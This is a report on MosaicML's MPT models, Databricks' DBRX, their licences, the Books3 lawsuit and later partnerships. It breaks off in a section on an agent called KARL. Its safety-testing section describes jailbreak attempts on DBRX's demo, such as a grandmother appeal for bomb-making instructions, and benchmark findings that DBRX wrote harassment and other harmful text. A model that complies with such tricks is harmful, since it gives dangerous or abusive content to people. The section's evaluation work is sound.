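# Databricks and MosaicML: the MPT and DBRX models and the case for open AI

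## MosaicML, the MPT models and the sale to Databricks, 2023

Databricks is a San Francisco company that sells a data platform called the Lakehouse, which businesses use to store, process and analyse large amounts of data and to run machine learning. Its founders earlier created Apache Spark, a free program for processing data across many computers. Databricks said it had more than 10,000 organisations as customers when it announced in June 2023 that it would buy MosaicML, a much smaller company (Databricks, 2023).

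Naveen Rao, Hanlin Tang, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin founded MosaicML to make training AI models cheaper and easier. The company sold a service in which customers supplied their own data and chose a model size, and MosaicML's software ran the training. In May and June 2023, MosaicML also released its own language models for free, the MPT (MosaicML Pretrained Transformer) series.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that hold what it has learned and determine its behaviour. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict the next token, using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter training run that adapts the model to a task or a style.

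The developer of a finished model has to decide how much of it to publish. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's, because the developer keeps the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold other parts. A model is open source in the strict sense only if its developer publishes the weights, the code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the model, under a licence that sets no limits on use. Many companies say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are available.

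A business that wanted its own language model in early 2023 had few good options. Meta's LLaMA was the obvious starting point, but its licence barred commercial use. Databricks' Dolly allowed commercial use but was built on a weaker base. Its 12-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned from Pythia-12B, which the research group EleutherAI had pretrained on 300 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for LLaMA. MosaicML drew these comparisons in *Introducing MPT-7B*, the post (now hosted by Databricks) that launched its first model. It expected its smaller instruction-following model to be "competitive with" the 12-billion-parameter Dolly. This was a guess based on the token counts, since the post doesn't test the two models against each other.

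### How MosaicML trained MPT-7B

MosaicML released MPT-7B on 5 May 2023. The model has 6.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on one trillion tokens of English text and code. Its model card, *MPT-7B*, lists ten data sources and the exact share of each. Nearly three quarters of the tokens came from filtered web crawls and 10% from program code. Wikipedia, academic papers, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and some smaller sources made up most of the rest. English Wikipedia is so small relative to the whole dataset that the model trained on it about eight times. Books supplied 3%, or 30 billion tokens, and the company was later sued over their use.

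The design was a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models of the time, with a few changes. The most visible change was in how the model handles word order. In a transformer's attention step, the model computes for each token how much weight to give every earlier token. This calculation ignores word order unless the designer adds information about it. A common method is to give each position its own learned set of numbers, called a position embedding, but a model trained on only 2,048 positions then has no embedding for position 2,049.

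MPT has no position embeddings. It uses a method called ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ − m × (i − j)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the standard measure of how relevant the earlier token j is to token i, and m is a fixed slope. Each of the model's 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) has its own slope, and the steeper the slope, the more the head favors nearby tokens. MosaicML trained MPT-7B on sequences of 2,048 tokens, but the formula works at any distance, including those not seen in training, so a user can raise the limit by changing one setting.

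The second change was to the optimizer, which uses the model's errors on each batch of text to make small changes to the weights. MosaicML replaced the usual choice, AdamW, with Lion, which stores one running average per parameter instead of two. Lion uses only the sign of the result, so all the weights move by about the same amount at each step. MosaicML credited it with steadier updates and with halving the optimizer's memory use. The company also reported that the run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can ruin weeks of training.

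Chips fail often in a cluster of hundreds, and at many labs engineers watched training runs day and night so that they could restart them. MPT-7B's run had four hardware failures in nine and a half days. Each time, MosaicML's software detected the fault, paused the job, excluded the broken machine and resumed training without human help. The data-loading software helped because it could resume from any point in the dataset without rereading everything before it. For a company selling a training service, this automatic recovery was probably the most persuasive part of the project, more so than the model.

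MosaicML put the cost at about $200,000, and the sum is easy to check. The run used 440 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at MosaicML's list price of $2 per chip per hour:

440 chips × 9.5 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $200,600

This is what a customer would have paid for one successful run. It excludes salaries and earlier experiments, such as those in which MosaicML found that code could make up as much as 20% of the training mix without hurting the model's English.

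Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, gives another check. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion, or about 4 × 10²². Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second, so 440 of them could in theory have done about 11 × 10²² in nine and a half days. The run therefore used roughly 36% of the chips' capacity, below the 40 to 60% that MosaicML advertised. The gap is not alarming, since the nine and a half days include restarts and pauses for testing, and the rule of thumb leaves out part of the attention arithmetic.

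MosaicML compared MPT-7B with LLaMA-7B on 12 tasks, made up of eleven public benchmarks and its own set of 2,117 Jeopardy questions. Both models answered without worked examples or specially tuned prompts. Each scored higher on six of the tasks, and both beat the other open models in the comparison, some of which were much larger. MosaicML ran these tests itself, but it published the testing software so that others could repeat them. MPT-7B had matched the smallest model in Meta's LLaMA family and, unlike that model, could be used commercially.

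### MPT-30B

MosaicML (2023) followed with the larger model on 22 June, in base, Instruct and Chat versions that could each take in 8,000 tokens at a time. Databricks' *MPT-30B*, the release post, describes two months of training that moved between several clusters of A100s as chips became available. In mid-June the company switched the unfinished run to 256 of Nvidia's newer H100s. The switch also advertised the company's platform by showing that it could move a partly trained model between kinds of chip.

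MosaicML claimed that MPT-30B was better than the original GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and competitive with LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, an open model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The Decoder's *MPT-30B new open source language model competes with OpenAI* noted that GPT-3 has about six times as many parameters as MPT-30B. It described MPT-30B as better than LLaMA and Falcon at coding and equal to or slightly behind them on other tasks, but warned that such claims were hard to verify.

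A later outside measure shows a real improvement over MPT-7B but makes the claim that MPT-30B was "competitive with LLaMA-30B" look generous. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score, and Epoch AI's *MPT-30B* gives the model 86, against 74 for MPT-7B. That score ties it with LLaMA-13B, a model less than half its size, and places it seventh of the 13 models that Epoch tracked at the time of release.

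People could do things with MPT-30B that no closed model allowed. Within a week of its release, the programmer Willison (2023) described in *abacaj/mpt-30B-inference* how he ran it on his own MacBook from a 19-gigabyte download. Thirty billion parameters at the usual two bytes each would fill 60 gigabytes, so someone had already compressed the weights to about five bits each and shared them, neither of which required MosaicML's permission.

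### The variants and their licences

MosaicML released MPT-7B with three fine-tuned versions, and the four models came under three different licences.

| Version | Fine-tuning data | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| StoryWriter-65k+ | fiction from Books3 | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Instruct | Dolly-15k; Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | CC BY-SA 3.0 | yes |
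| Chat | ShareGPT-Vicuna, HC3, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct; Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | no |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The other two are Creative Commons licences. Under both, anyone who publishes an adapted version must keep the same terms, and the last one, marked "NC", also prohibits commercial use.

The differences come from the fine-tuning data. MosaicML wanted businesses to be able to use Instruct, so it began with Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks employees had written for Dolly and the company had released for commercial use. It then added enough of Anthropic's data to make the set four times as large. MosaicML was therefore already using Databricks' data seven weeks before the two companies announced the sale.

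MPT-7B-Chat drew on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and on the Alpaca data, which Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and OpenAI's terms restrict it where the result would compete with OpenAI. The Alpaca data was also for non-commercial use only. A company that wanted a chatbot for its customers therefore could not simply use MPT-7B-Chat, even though it looked the most like a finished product. The company had to start from the Base or Instruct version and fine-tune it further, which was the service that MosaicML sold.

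StoryWriter was MosaicML's main demonstration of ALiBi. The company fine-tuned the base model for 2,500 steps on 65,000-token excerpts from novels, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Most open models of the time accepted between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the longest version of GPT-4 accepted 32,000. MosaicML gave StoryWriter the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, about 68,000 tokens, and had it write an epilogue. Other trials went up to 84,000 tokens. These trials showed that the model could accept a whole novel, but not how much of the novel it used, because ALiBi penalizes distant tokens more heavily and writing an epilogue does not test recall of the first chapter.

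By the strict definition, the base model came closer to open source than most models called open source. MosaicML published the weights, the training code and the recipe for the data, and the Apache 2.0 licence sets no limits on use. The weak point was the books in the training data. The criteria in OSAI Index's *MPT*, an entry in a public rating of how open AI models are, include approved open licences for every part of a project, including its data sources. A model trained on copyrighted books without permission cannot meet that criterion.

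### Books3 and the authors' lawsuit

Books3 was a dataset of books in plain text that circulated freely among AI developers. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represents the plaintiffs, says in *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement* that Books3 derives from Bibliotik, a "shadow library" that shares copyrighted e-books without permission. It also says that the "Books" part of RedPajama, a public dataset that MosaicML used for pretraining, is a copy of Books3. If so, the same pirated books went into the base models as well as StoryWriter. The website Hugging Face, which had hosted Books3, took it down in October 2023 over reported copyright infringement, so nobody can now rebuild StoryWriter's training data from that source.

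Oddly, MosaicML's licences forbade commercial use of the model trained on chatbot transcripts but allowed it for the one trained on novels from Books3.

On 8 March 2024 a group of authors sued Databricks and MosaicML in federal court in San Francisco, on behalf of themselves and other writers in the same position. The plaintiffs are now Stewart O'Nan, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene, Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds. They want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction of the copies. Much of their case came from MosaicML's openness about its data, since the release post and the published data tables named the books datasets.

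The companies no longer dispute the basic facts about MPT. In Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 May, they admit that MosaicML downloaded Books3 and RedPajama's books and stored copies in the cloud. They also admit that it trained MPT-7B, MPT-30B and StoryWriter on the RedPajama books and fine-tuned StoryWriter on fiction from Books3. Their defence is fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh, among other things, whether the copying serves a new ("transformative") purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

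The authors had more difficulty with their claim about DBRX, the model that the merged company released in March 2024. Databricks has not published DBRX's training data. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025) reported that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the allegations were "far too generalized". The authors then used material from Databricks' internal documents to allege that the company had copied their books while developing DBRX, though not that the books were in its final training data. Databricks replied that copying during development was too remote from the finished model to count. Breyer let the claim go ahead in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026), dated 21 April. He deferred the question of remoteness until there was evidence,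 and noted that the defendants "may ultimately prevail on this issue". Databricks continues to deny that the activities in question were part of DBRX's development.

Both sides have since asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and they mainly dispute whether the source of the copies matters. Two earlier rulings in the same district, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, held that training a model is a transformative use. The authors argue that this does not protect a company that took its copies from a pirate source. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which a digital-rights group and a technology-industry coalition filed in support of Databricks, argues that copyright law contains no such "data provenance requirement" and that downloading a work for a fair purpose is also fair. The brief concedes that the judge in the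 Anthropic case expressed doubts about pirated copies, but notes that he did not base his decision on those doubts.

In the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), three trade groups argue that training is not transformative, because a language model exploits books for their expression and then produces substitutes for them. They also argue that unlicensed copying undercuts a growing market in licences for AI training. For Databricks, the question of how it obtained the books looks more dangerous than the question of training itself, because earlier rulings on training support its side and it has already admitted downloading Books3.

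The court has moved the hearing on the summary judgment motions from 30 October to 18 December 2026, by video only, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). It has not set a trial date. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a running log of the suit, lists only four AI copyright cases that have reached summary judgment, not including one already on appeal.

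### The sale

Databricks announced the purchase on 26 June 2023, four days after the release of MPT-30B, and the deal closed in July. The price was about $1.3 billion, including retention packages for employees. Databricks paid in its own stock, according to Beltran (2023) in *Databricks says it's buying MosaicML in a bid to 'democratize A.I.'*. MosaicML had 62 employees and had raised $64 million, so the price came to roughly $21 million per employee and 20 times the amount raised. Its investors exchanged shares in one private company for shares in another, and would have to wait for Databricks to go public or find a buyer before they could cash out.

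Databricks wanted to keep its customers' AI work next to their data. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Beltran that the heads of start-ups had been asking him for months whether they could build their own models or only companies with massive funding could. Databricks already held the data such models would learn from, and MosaicML had the tools to train them. Customers who combined the two would have less reason to send their records to OpenAI or Google.

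Rao, who has since left Databricks, described MosaicML's aim as making large-scale training "more accessible to everyone". The sale's more tangible benefit was access to Databricks' 10,000 customers. MosaicML had far fewer, among them the code-writing start-up Replit and the Allen Institute for AI.

The announcement oversold the product somewhat. Databricks promised that training and using language models would cost "thousands of dollars, not millions", and that customers could train models with billions of parameters in hours. MosaicML's figures support this for fine-tuning, which cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars for each MPT-7B variant. But pretraining MPT-7B, a small model even in 2023, had taken nine and a half days and cost $200,000.

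MosaicML was open about the commercial purpose of MPT. "Think of MPT-7B as a demonstration," its staff wrote in the release post, which also invited readers to sign up and train their own models on the same platform. Databricks counted 3.3 million downloads of MPT-7B by the time of the sale, none of which brought in money directly. Giving models away to sell training pays only if enough customers want to train their own, and Databricks' $1.3 billion purchase in the summer of 2023 was a bet that they would. The merged team later measured the training efficiency of DBRX against that of MPT.

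## DBRX, March 2024: design, results, licence and safety testing

Databricks released DBRX on 27 March 2024, eight months after completing its purchase of MosaicML. The team behind MPT led the work. DBRX came in a pretrained version (DBRX Base) and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions (DBRX Instruct). It has 132 billion parameters, more than four times as many as MPT-30B, but uses only 36 billion of them on any one token.

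### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. These networks hold most of a large model's parameters. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all of these parameters for every token.

A mixture-of-experts model has several smaller networks, called experts, in place of the single one. A router, which is a small set of weights, gives each expert a score for the token at hand. Only the k highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

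output(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives that output. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Each layer has its own router, and the same token can take a different route in each.

DBRX has 40 layers with 16 experts each, and every token goes to 4 of the 16, according to *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024). If the experts hold E billion parameters and the rest of the model holds S billion, then E + S = 132 (the total) and E/4 + S = 36 (the parameters active for each token), so E is roughly 128 and S roughly 4.

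Two earlier open-weight models, Mixtral from the French company Mistral and Grok-1 from Elon Musk's xAI, also used a quarter of their experts per token, but they had 8 larger experts and chose 2. In Databricks' *Introducing DBRX*, the launch post, the company pointed out that smaller experts allow 65 times as many combinations:

- 4 of 16: (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1,820
- 2 of 8: (8 × 7) / (2 × 1) = 28

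Databricks said that this improved quality but gave no figures. Later evidence supports the claim. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on another mixture-of-experts model, compared different numbers of experts while holding the total and active parameters fixed. More and smaller experts gave better results, but with diminishing returns. The step up to 64 experts with 8 active, which allows over four billion combinations, improved test results by only 1–2%. The factor of 65 is therefore arithmetically correct but a poor guide to how much DBRX gained.

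The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 264 gigabytes. Databricks' code page, *DBRX*, recommends at least 320 gigabytes of memory, or four large Nvidia chips. Owners of a 64-gigabyte Apple laptop could run only a heavily compressed copy. The saved computation made DBRX fast for its size. Databricks measured up to twice the output of Meta's dense LLaMA2-70B on the same hardware, and two to three times what a dense model of 132 billion parameters would produce.

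The team also replaced ALiBi, the distance penalty that had let MPT accept whole novels, with rotary position encodings. These rotate each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. Databricks trained DBRX on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens.

### Training and cost

Databricks pretrained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens of text and code, twelve times as many as MPT-7B, and changed the mix of data as training went on. It used 3,072 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The main work, including fine-tuning and testing, took three months and followed many months of smaller experiments. In the rule of thumb for training compute, only the active parameters count here, since an idle expert does no arithmetic:

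6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is more than 60 times the compute of MPT-7B.

At launch, Databricks said DBRX had cost about $10 million and taken two months to train, according to RetailWire's *Databricks Spent $10 Million To Develop New DBRX Generative AI Model*. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who reviewed the model that week in Interconnects' *DBRX*, estimated $10–30 million. In June 2026, Ghodsi said in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* that Databricks had spent about $20 million on the cluster, but only $4 million of that on the run that produced DBRX. He said the rest paid for idle chips, smaller trial runs and mistakes.

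Ghodsi's figures are plausible. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that rate, the cluster would have needed about 25 days for the final run, or 1.8 million chip-hours. A cost of $4 million for that run works out at $2.20 per chip-hour, a believable price. At the same price, $20 million would rent the whole cluster for about four months. The $10 million announced in 2024 matches neither his figure for the final run nor his total.

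MosaicML's $200,000 price for MPT-7B encouraged customers to budget for one successful run, but they could end up paying several times as much. Databricks did, despite having one of the more experienced teams in the business.

### Results against rival models

Databricks claimed that DBRX was the best of the established open models, better than GPT-3.5 and competitive with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Most of the evidence comes from three public tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. HumanEval tests whether short Python programs written by the model work when run. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The scores below come from Databricks, which took many of the rival models' results from their developers or a public leaderboard.

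| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX Instruct | 73.7% | 70.1% | 66.9% or 72.8% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 71.4% | 54.8% | 61.1% |
| Grok-1 | 73.0% | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B Chat | 63.9% | 32.2% | 26.7% or 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 67.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.9% | 95.0% |

DBRX was clearly better than Mixtral at programming, but its lead over Grok-1 is less certain. It scored seven percentage points higher than Grok-1 on HumanEval, a difference of about 11 of the test's 164 problems, and chance alone can shift a single score by three or four points. On MMLU the two models are 0.7 points apart. Still, DBRX achieved these scores with about 40% of Grok-1's parameters.

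GSM8K has double entries because Databricks used two versions of the test software. The older version sometimes failed to find the final answer in a model's written solution. Databricks used it to compare DBRX with other open models because the public leaderboard had scored them with it. The corrected version raised DBRX's score from 66.9% to 72.8%, and Databricks used the higher score against closed models. The company disclosed this in a footnote, and the choice seems fair. But the correction changed DBRX's score by 5.9 points, slightly more than its 5.8-point lead over Mixtral, and LLaMA2-70B Chat's by nearly 22, so small differences on this test meant little unless the same version had produced both scores.

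The claim about GPT-3.5 is weaker because, according to another footnote, the GPT-3.5 scores in the table come from OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, which was a year old by then. Databricks also tested the version of GPT-3.5 that customers could buy in March 2024. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, that version scored 8.58 out of 10 against 8.39 for DBRX. DBRX beat it on other tasks. When given ten Wikipedia passages with each question, a set-up close to how businesses use such models, DBRX answered 60.0% of one question set correctly, against 57.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 59.1% for Mixtral and 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

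The scores Databricks reported for DBRX are probably accurate, since outsiders could download the weights and most of the test software and would soon have noticed a false number. Databricks even credited Mixtral's base model with a higher HumanEval score than its own tests had found. Its choice of tests is more open to question. DBRX led Mixtral by 1.8 points on the public leaderboard's average and by 6.1 on the Databricks Gauntlet, the company's own average over more than 30 tasks. Part of that difference is legitimate, because the Gauntlet includes programming and the leaderboard did not. Databricks also kept the training data private, so outsiders cannot check how many of the test questions were in it.

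Interconnects quotes Frankle, who led the team, as doubting that "any of these eval metrics capture what we care about".

### What made training cheaper

The efficiency experiments are better evidence of the team's progress than the rankings. Databricks trained several small models and compared them with MPT-7B and LLaMA2-13B on the Gauntlet. "Dense-A" is a conventional model of MPT-7B's size trained on the new data, and the "MoE" models are smaller models in the DBRX family.

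| Model | Active parameters | Gauntlet score | Compute (MoE-A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, 1 trillion tokens | 6.7 billion | 30.9% | 3.7 |
| Dense-A, 1 trillion tokens | 6.7 billion | 39.0% | 3.7 |
| Dense-A, 500 billion tokens | 6.7 billion | 32.1% | 1.85 |
| MoE-A | 2.2 billion | 30.5% | 1 |

MoE-A nearly matched MPT-7B with 3.7 times less compute, which is the basis for the company's claim that its whole method had become almost four times as efficient in ten months. Dense-A scored slightly higher than MPT-7B with half as many tokens, and so half the compute. Better data therefore accounts for a factor of about 2, and the remaining factor of 1.85 (3.7 / 2) comes from the expert design and other changes to the architecture and optimizer.

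Neither factor is exact. Databricks had also switched to GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, so 500 billion new tokens probably contain more text than 500 billion old ones. Databricks acknowledged that this may account for some of the "data" gain. The design factor of 1.85 is probably a little too high, because MoE-A scored 1.6 points lower than the Dense-A model it replaces in the calculation.

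Databricks offered another comparison as evidence for the mixture-of-experts design. A larger relative of DBRX, with 6.6 billion active parameters, scored 45.5% on the Gauntlet, while Meta's LLaMA2-13B scored 43.8% with 1.7 times the compute. But Meta trained its model on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The published results don't compare a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data to the same score, which would have settled the matter.

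By the rule of thumb, training MoE-A also took only about 10²² operations, less than a two-hundredth of the number used for DBRX. It is unknown whether the savings held at full size, since Databricks would have had to train a second large model to find out. Rao saw the results as part of a trend he called "Mosaic's Law", in which the cost of a given level of capability falls by three-quarters every year. The experiments fit that pace, but they cover only ten months and one company's models.

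### The licence

In its press release, Databricks (2024) compared DBRX with "all established open source models". The licence was a good deal stricter than the Apache 2.0 terms of MPT-7B's base model. Under the Databricks Open Model License, which Databricks (2024) wrote for DBRX, people may use, change and redistribute the model for free, including commercially, on these main conditions:

- They may not use DBRX, any modified version or any of its outputs to improve another large language model.
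- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when DBRX came out must ask for a separate licence, which Databricks can refuse.
- They must follow an acceptable use policy, which Databricks keeps on its website.
- They must make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version.
- They lose the licence if they sue anyone on the grounds that DBRX or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

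Meta set the same 700-million-user rule for Llama 2, and it affects only a few very large companies. The rule doesn't apply to a company that passes the limit after the release date, because the user count is fixed on that date.

The rule on outputs is much more restrictive. A hospital would breach the licence if it had DBRX summarise patient records and then used the summaries to fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model from another family, which is a common way to cut costs. The ban is broader than OpenAI's limit on distillation, and it came less than a year after MosaicML had used ChatGPT conversations to train MPT-7B-Chat. Lambert found the clause surprising and wrote in Interconnects that the people he knew at Mosaic did not want it.

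The use policy contains more rules than a typical software licence. Halfacree's *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM* highlights its bans on medical advice meant to replace a professional's and on publishing machine-generated information without labelling it. Databricks also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. It is hard to see how the company could do this remotely when the weights run on a customer's own machines. It can cut off customers of its own service, but otherwise it would have to go to court.

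Halfacree called the licence "semi-open", and Synthedia's *Databricks Claims a Performance Lead with a New Open LLM* asked whether DBRX was worth the legal risk when Grok-1 came under Apache 2.0. The risk was probably small for most businesses, unless they planned to train other models on DBRX's outputs. DBRX does not meet the strict definition of open source, and the licence is only one reason. Databricks published neither the training data nor a list of its sources, and it trained the model with proprietary versions of its public software libraries. Users needed manual approval to download the base model. Of the six mixture-of-experts models compared in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, including DBRX, only OLMoE could be fully reproduced.

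"Open-weight" is the accurate term for DBRX, which was less open than MPT because Databricks did not publish lists of its training data as it had for MPT. Databricks gave no reason in the launch post, but authors had used the MPT lists in a lawsuit over Books3, filed only 19 days before the release.

### Safety testing

Databricks published almost nothing on safety. In the launch post, it listed "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, among the stages of its three months' work, and said that it collected human feedback for "quality and safety improvements". It did not describe the tests or report any results. In the model card, *DBRX Instruct*, the company warned that the model could produce inaccurate, biased or offensive text and recommended that anyone using it run further safety tests for their own purposes.

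The public demonstration gave a misleading impression of DBRX's safety because a separate filter was checking its answers. Lambert became suspicious when he tried several well-known tricks to get bomb-making instructions, such as an appeal to a grandmother's lost recipe, and got the same one-sentence refusal each time. One of the leaders of the fine-tuning work confirmed to him that there was a filter. People who downloaded the weights did not get it, and Interconnects advised them to repeat the safety checks on the model itself.

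Outside researchers tested DBRX's safety within months of its release. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew up 314 risk categories from government regulations and companies' own use policies, then wrote 5,694 prompts to cover them and gave these to 22 models. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human judges. DBRX Instruct refused 15% of the prompts, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89%.

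Answering some of those requests is not obviously wrong. The prompts include a request to decide whether a bank customer qualifies for a loan, and most of the models gave a decision. A company selling to banks might well want that, and Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything would not be ideal. But DBRX also complied often in categories where other models refused, including plainly criminal activity, so the breadth of the test doesn't fully explain DBRX's result.

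A later Stanford evaluation, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), found similar results. It ran 24 models through five safety tests. DBRX's result on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests such as writing a phishing email, was the second-worst of all 120. In one example, DBRX wrote a long paragraph of abuse aimed at a gay or transgender person, a request Claude had refused. The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade DBRX's answers, but it left more than a quarter of them ungraded, mostly because it refused to judge such harmful text. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share several researchers and a judge model, but they used different prompts.

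Publishing the weights does not alone explain these scores. Llama 3 70B, another open-weight model, scored 0.64 on HarmBench, where 1 means no harmful answers. Anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away, so refusals protect less in an open-weight model than in a closed one. DBRX was also weaker than closed models already on sale, which limits how much new danger it could have added. The more practical problem was that the licence made Databricks' customers responsible for the outputs, while the company had given them no results to help them judge the risk.

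### Reception and Llama 3

Lambert called DBRX the best open model "on absolute performance", though he thought Mixtral, with about a third of the active parameters, was still more efficient. The Stack described DBRX as the most powerful open model yet, based on the benchmarks. MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models* later reported that it had a reputation for speed and had proved useful at large companies. Databricks used the model's ranking partly to sell its training platform. Rao called DBRX "a demonstration" of the platform, almost the same words MosaicML had used for MPT-7B, and Frankle said the tools behind the model mattered more than the model itself.

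DBRX's lead lasted about three weeks. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% on MMLU and 81.7% on HumanEval by Meta's own tests, well ahead of DBRX on both. Meta had trained a dense model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some 2.4 times the compute used for DBRX. DBRX's efficient design could not make up for that difference in spending, which Meta could afford to repeat. Databricks had promised "much more to come" on DBRX but later withdrew the model from its own service.

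## From training open models to serving other companies' models, 2024 to 2026

Databricks kept DBRX on sale for a year after Llama 3 had overtaken it. Customers could pay by the token or reserve computing capacity. According to Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, the company ended pay-per-token access on 30 April 2025 and reserved capacity on 19 December 2025. It also removed DBRX from its fine-tuning service on 30 April, according to the release notes in Databricks' *April 2025* (2025). The company had ended pay-per-token access to the MPT models in August 2024, and it withdrew them completely on 19 December 2025. Databricks told pay-per-token customers to move to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Software that still called DBRX through the service stopped working, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

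Databricks does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight model since. Its retirement schedule lists no such model. The open-weight families it counts in its AI Index, a set of statistics on customers' use of AI, all come from other companies: GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma.

These models now go out of date quickly. On 30 October 2026, Databricks retired a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that apparently dated from 13 August. DBRX, by comparison, had 13 months of pay-per-token service. A company that wanted to keep selling a competitive model of its own would have to pay for a new one several times a year.

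### Agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

On 26 March 2025, nearly a year after DBRX's release, Databricks and Anthropic announced a five-year agreement to offer Anthropic's closed Claude models on the Databricks platform. The Decoder's *Anthropic and Databricks close 100 million dollar deal for AI agents* put the deal's value at $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks partners with Anthropic and touts breakthrough in reinforcement learning* (2025) noted that Databricks' rival Snowflake had recently made a similar arrangement.

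Databricks (2025) announced a partnership with Google on 12 June, and two Gemini models became generally available on the platform in November, as Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Gemini models go GA on Databricks* (2025) reported. The OpenAI agreement, also for $100 million, came on 25 September 2025. The technology news site DIGIT reported that Databricks must pay regardless of results. Databricks therefore has a direct financial reason to get customers using OpenAI's closed models, whatever its leaders say in favour of open ones. OpenAI already processed data on Databricks' platform, and Databricks was among the first to host OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, according to the companies' press release on AAP.

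Rao left his post as head of AI the same month. Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025) reported on 12 September that he would become an adviser and that Databricks planned to invest in his new company. That company, Unconventional, is trying to build analog computers for AI, which would compute with continuous physical quantities instead of ones and zeros. a16z, an investor in Unconventional, lists Michael Carbin, another of MosaicML's four founders, as a co-founder.

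### Research on other companies' models

After DBRX, the research group turned to adapting existing open-weight models to business tasks. On the day of the Anthropic announcement, it published a method called Test-time Adaptive Optimization (TAO). Businesses often have thousands of questions from staff or customers but few correct answers to train a model on, and the method needs only the questions. The model writes several answers to each question, a separate scoring model rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The extra computation happens during tuning, so the tuned model costs no more to run. In a broad trial with 175,000 prompts, Databricks' *TAO* reported gains of 2.4 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B, with no improvement in coding.

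A year later the group applied a related idea to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for searching large collections of documents. The team began with GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and gave it a single tool, a search engine. When the agent's record of its work grows too long, the agent writes itself a summary and continues from that. Training went as follows:

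1. The model explored a collection of documents and wrote questions, with answers, about what it found. A filter removed any that duplicated test questions.
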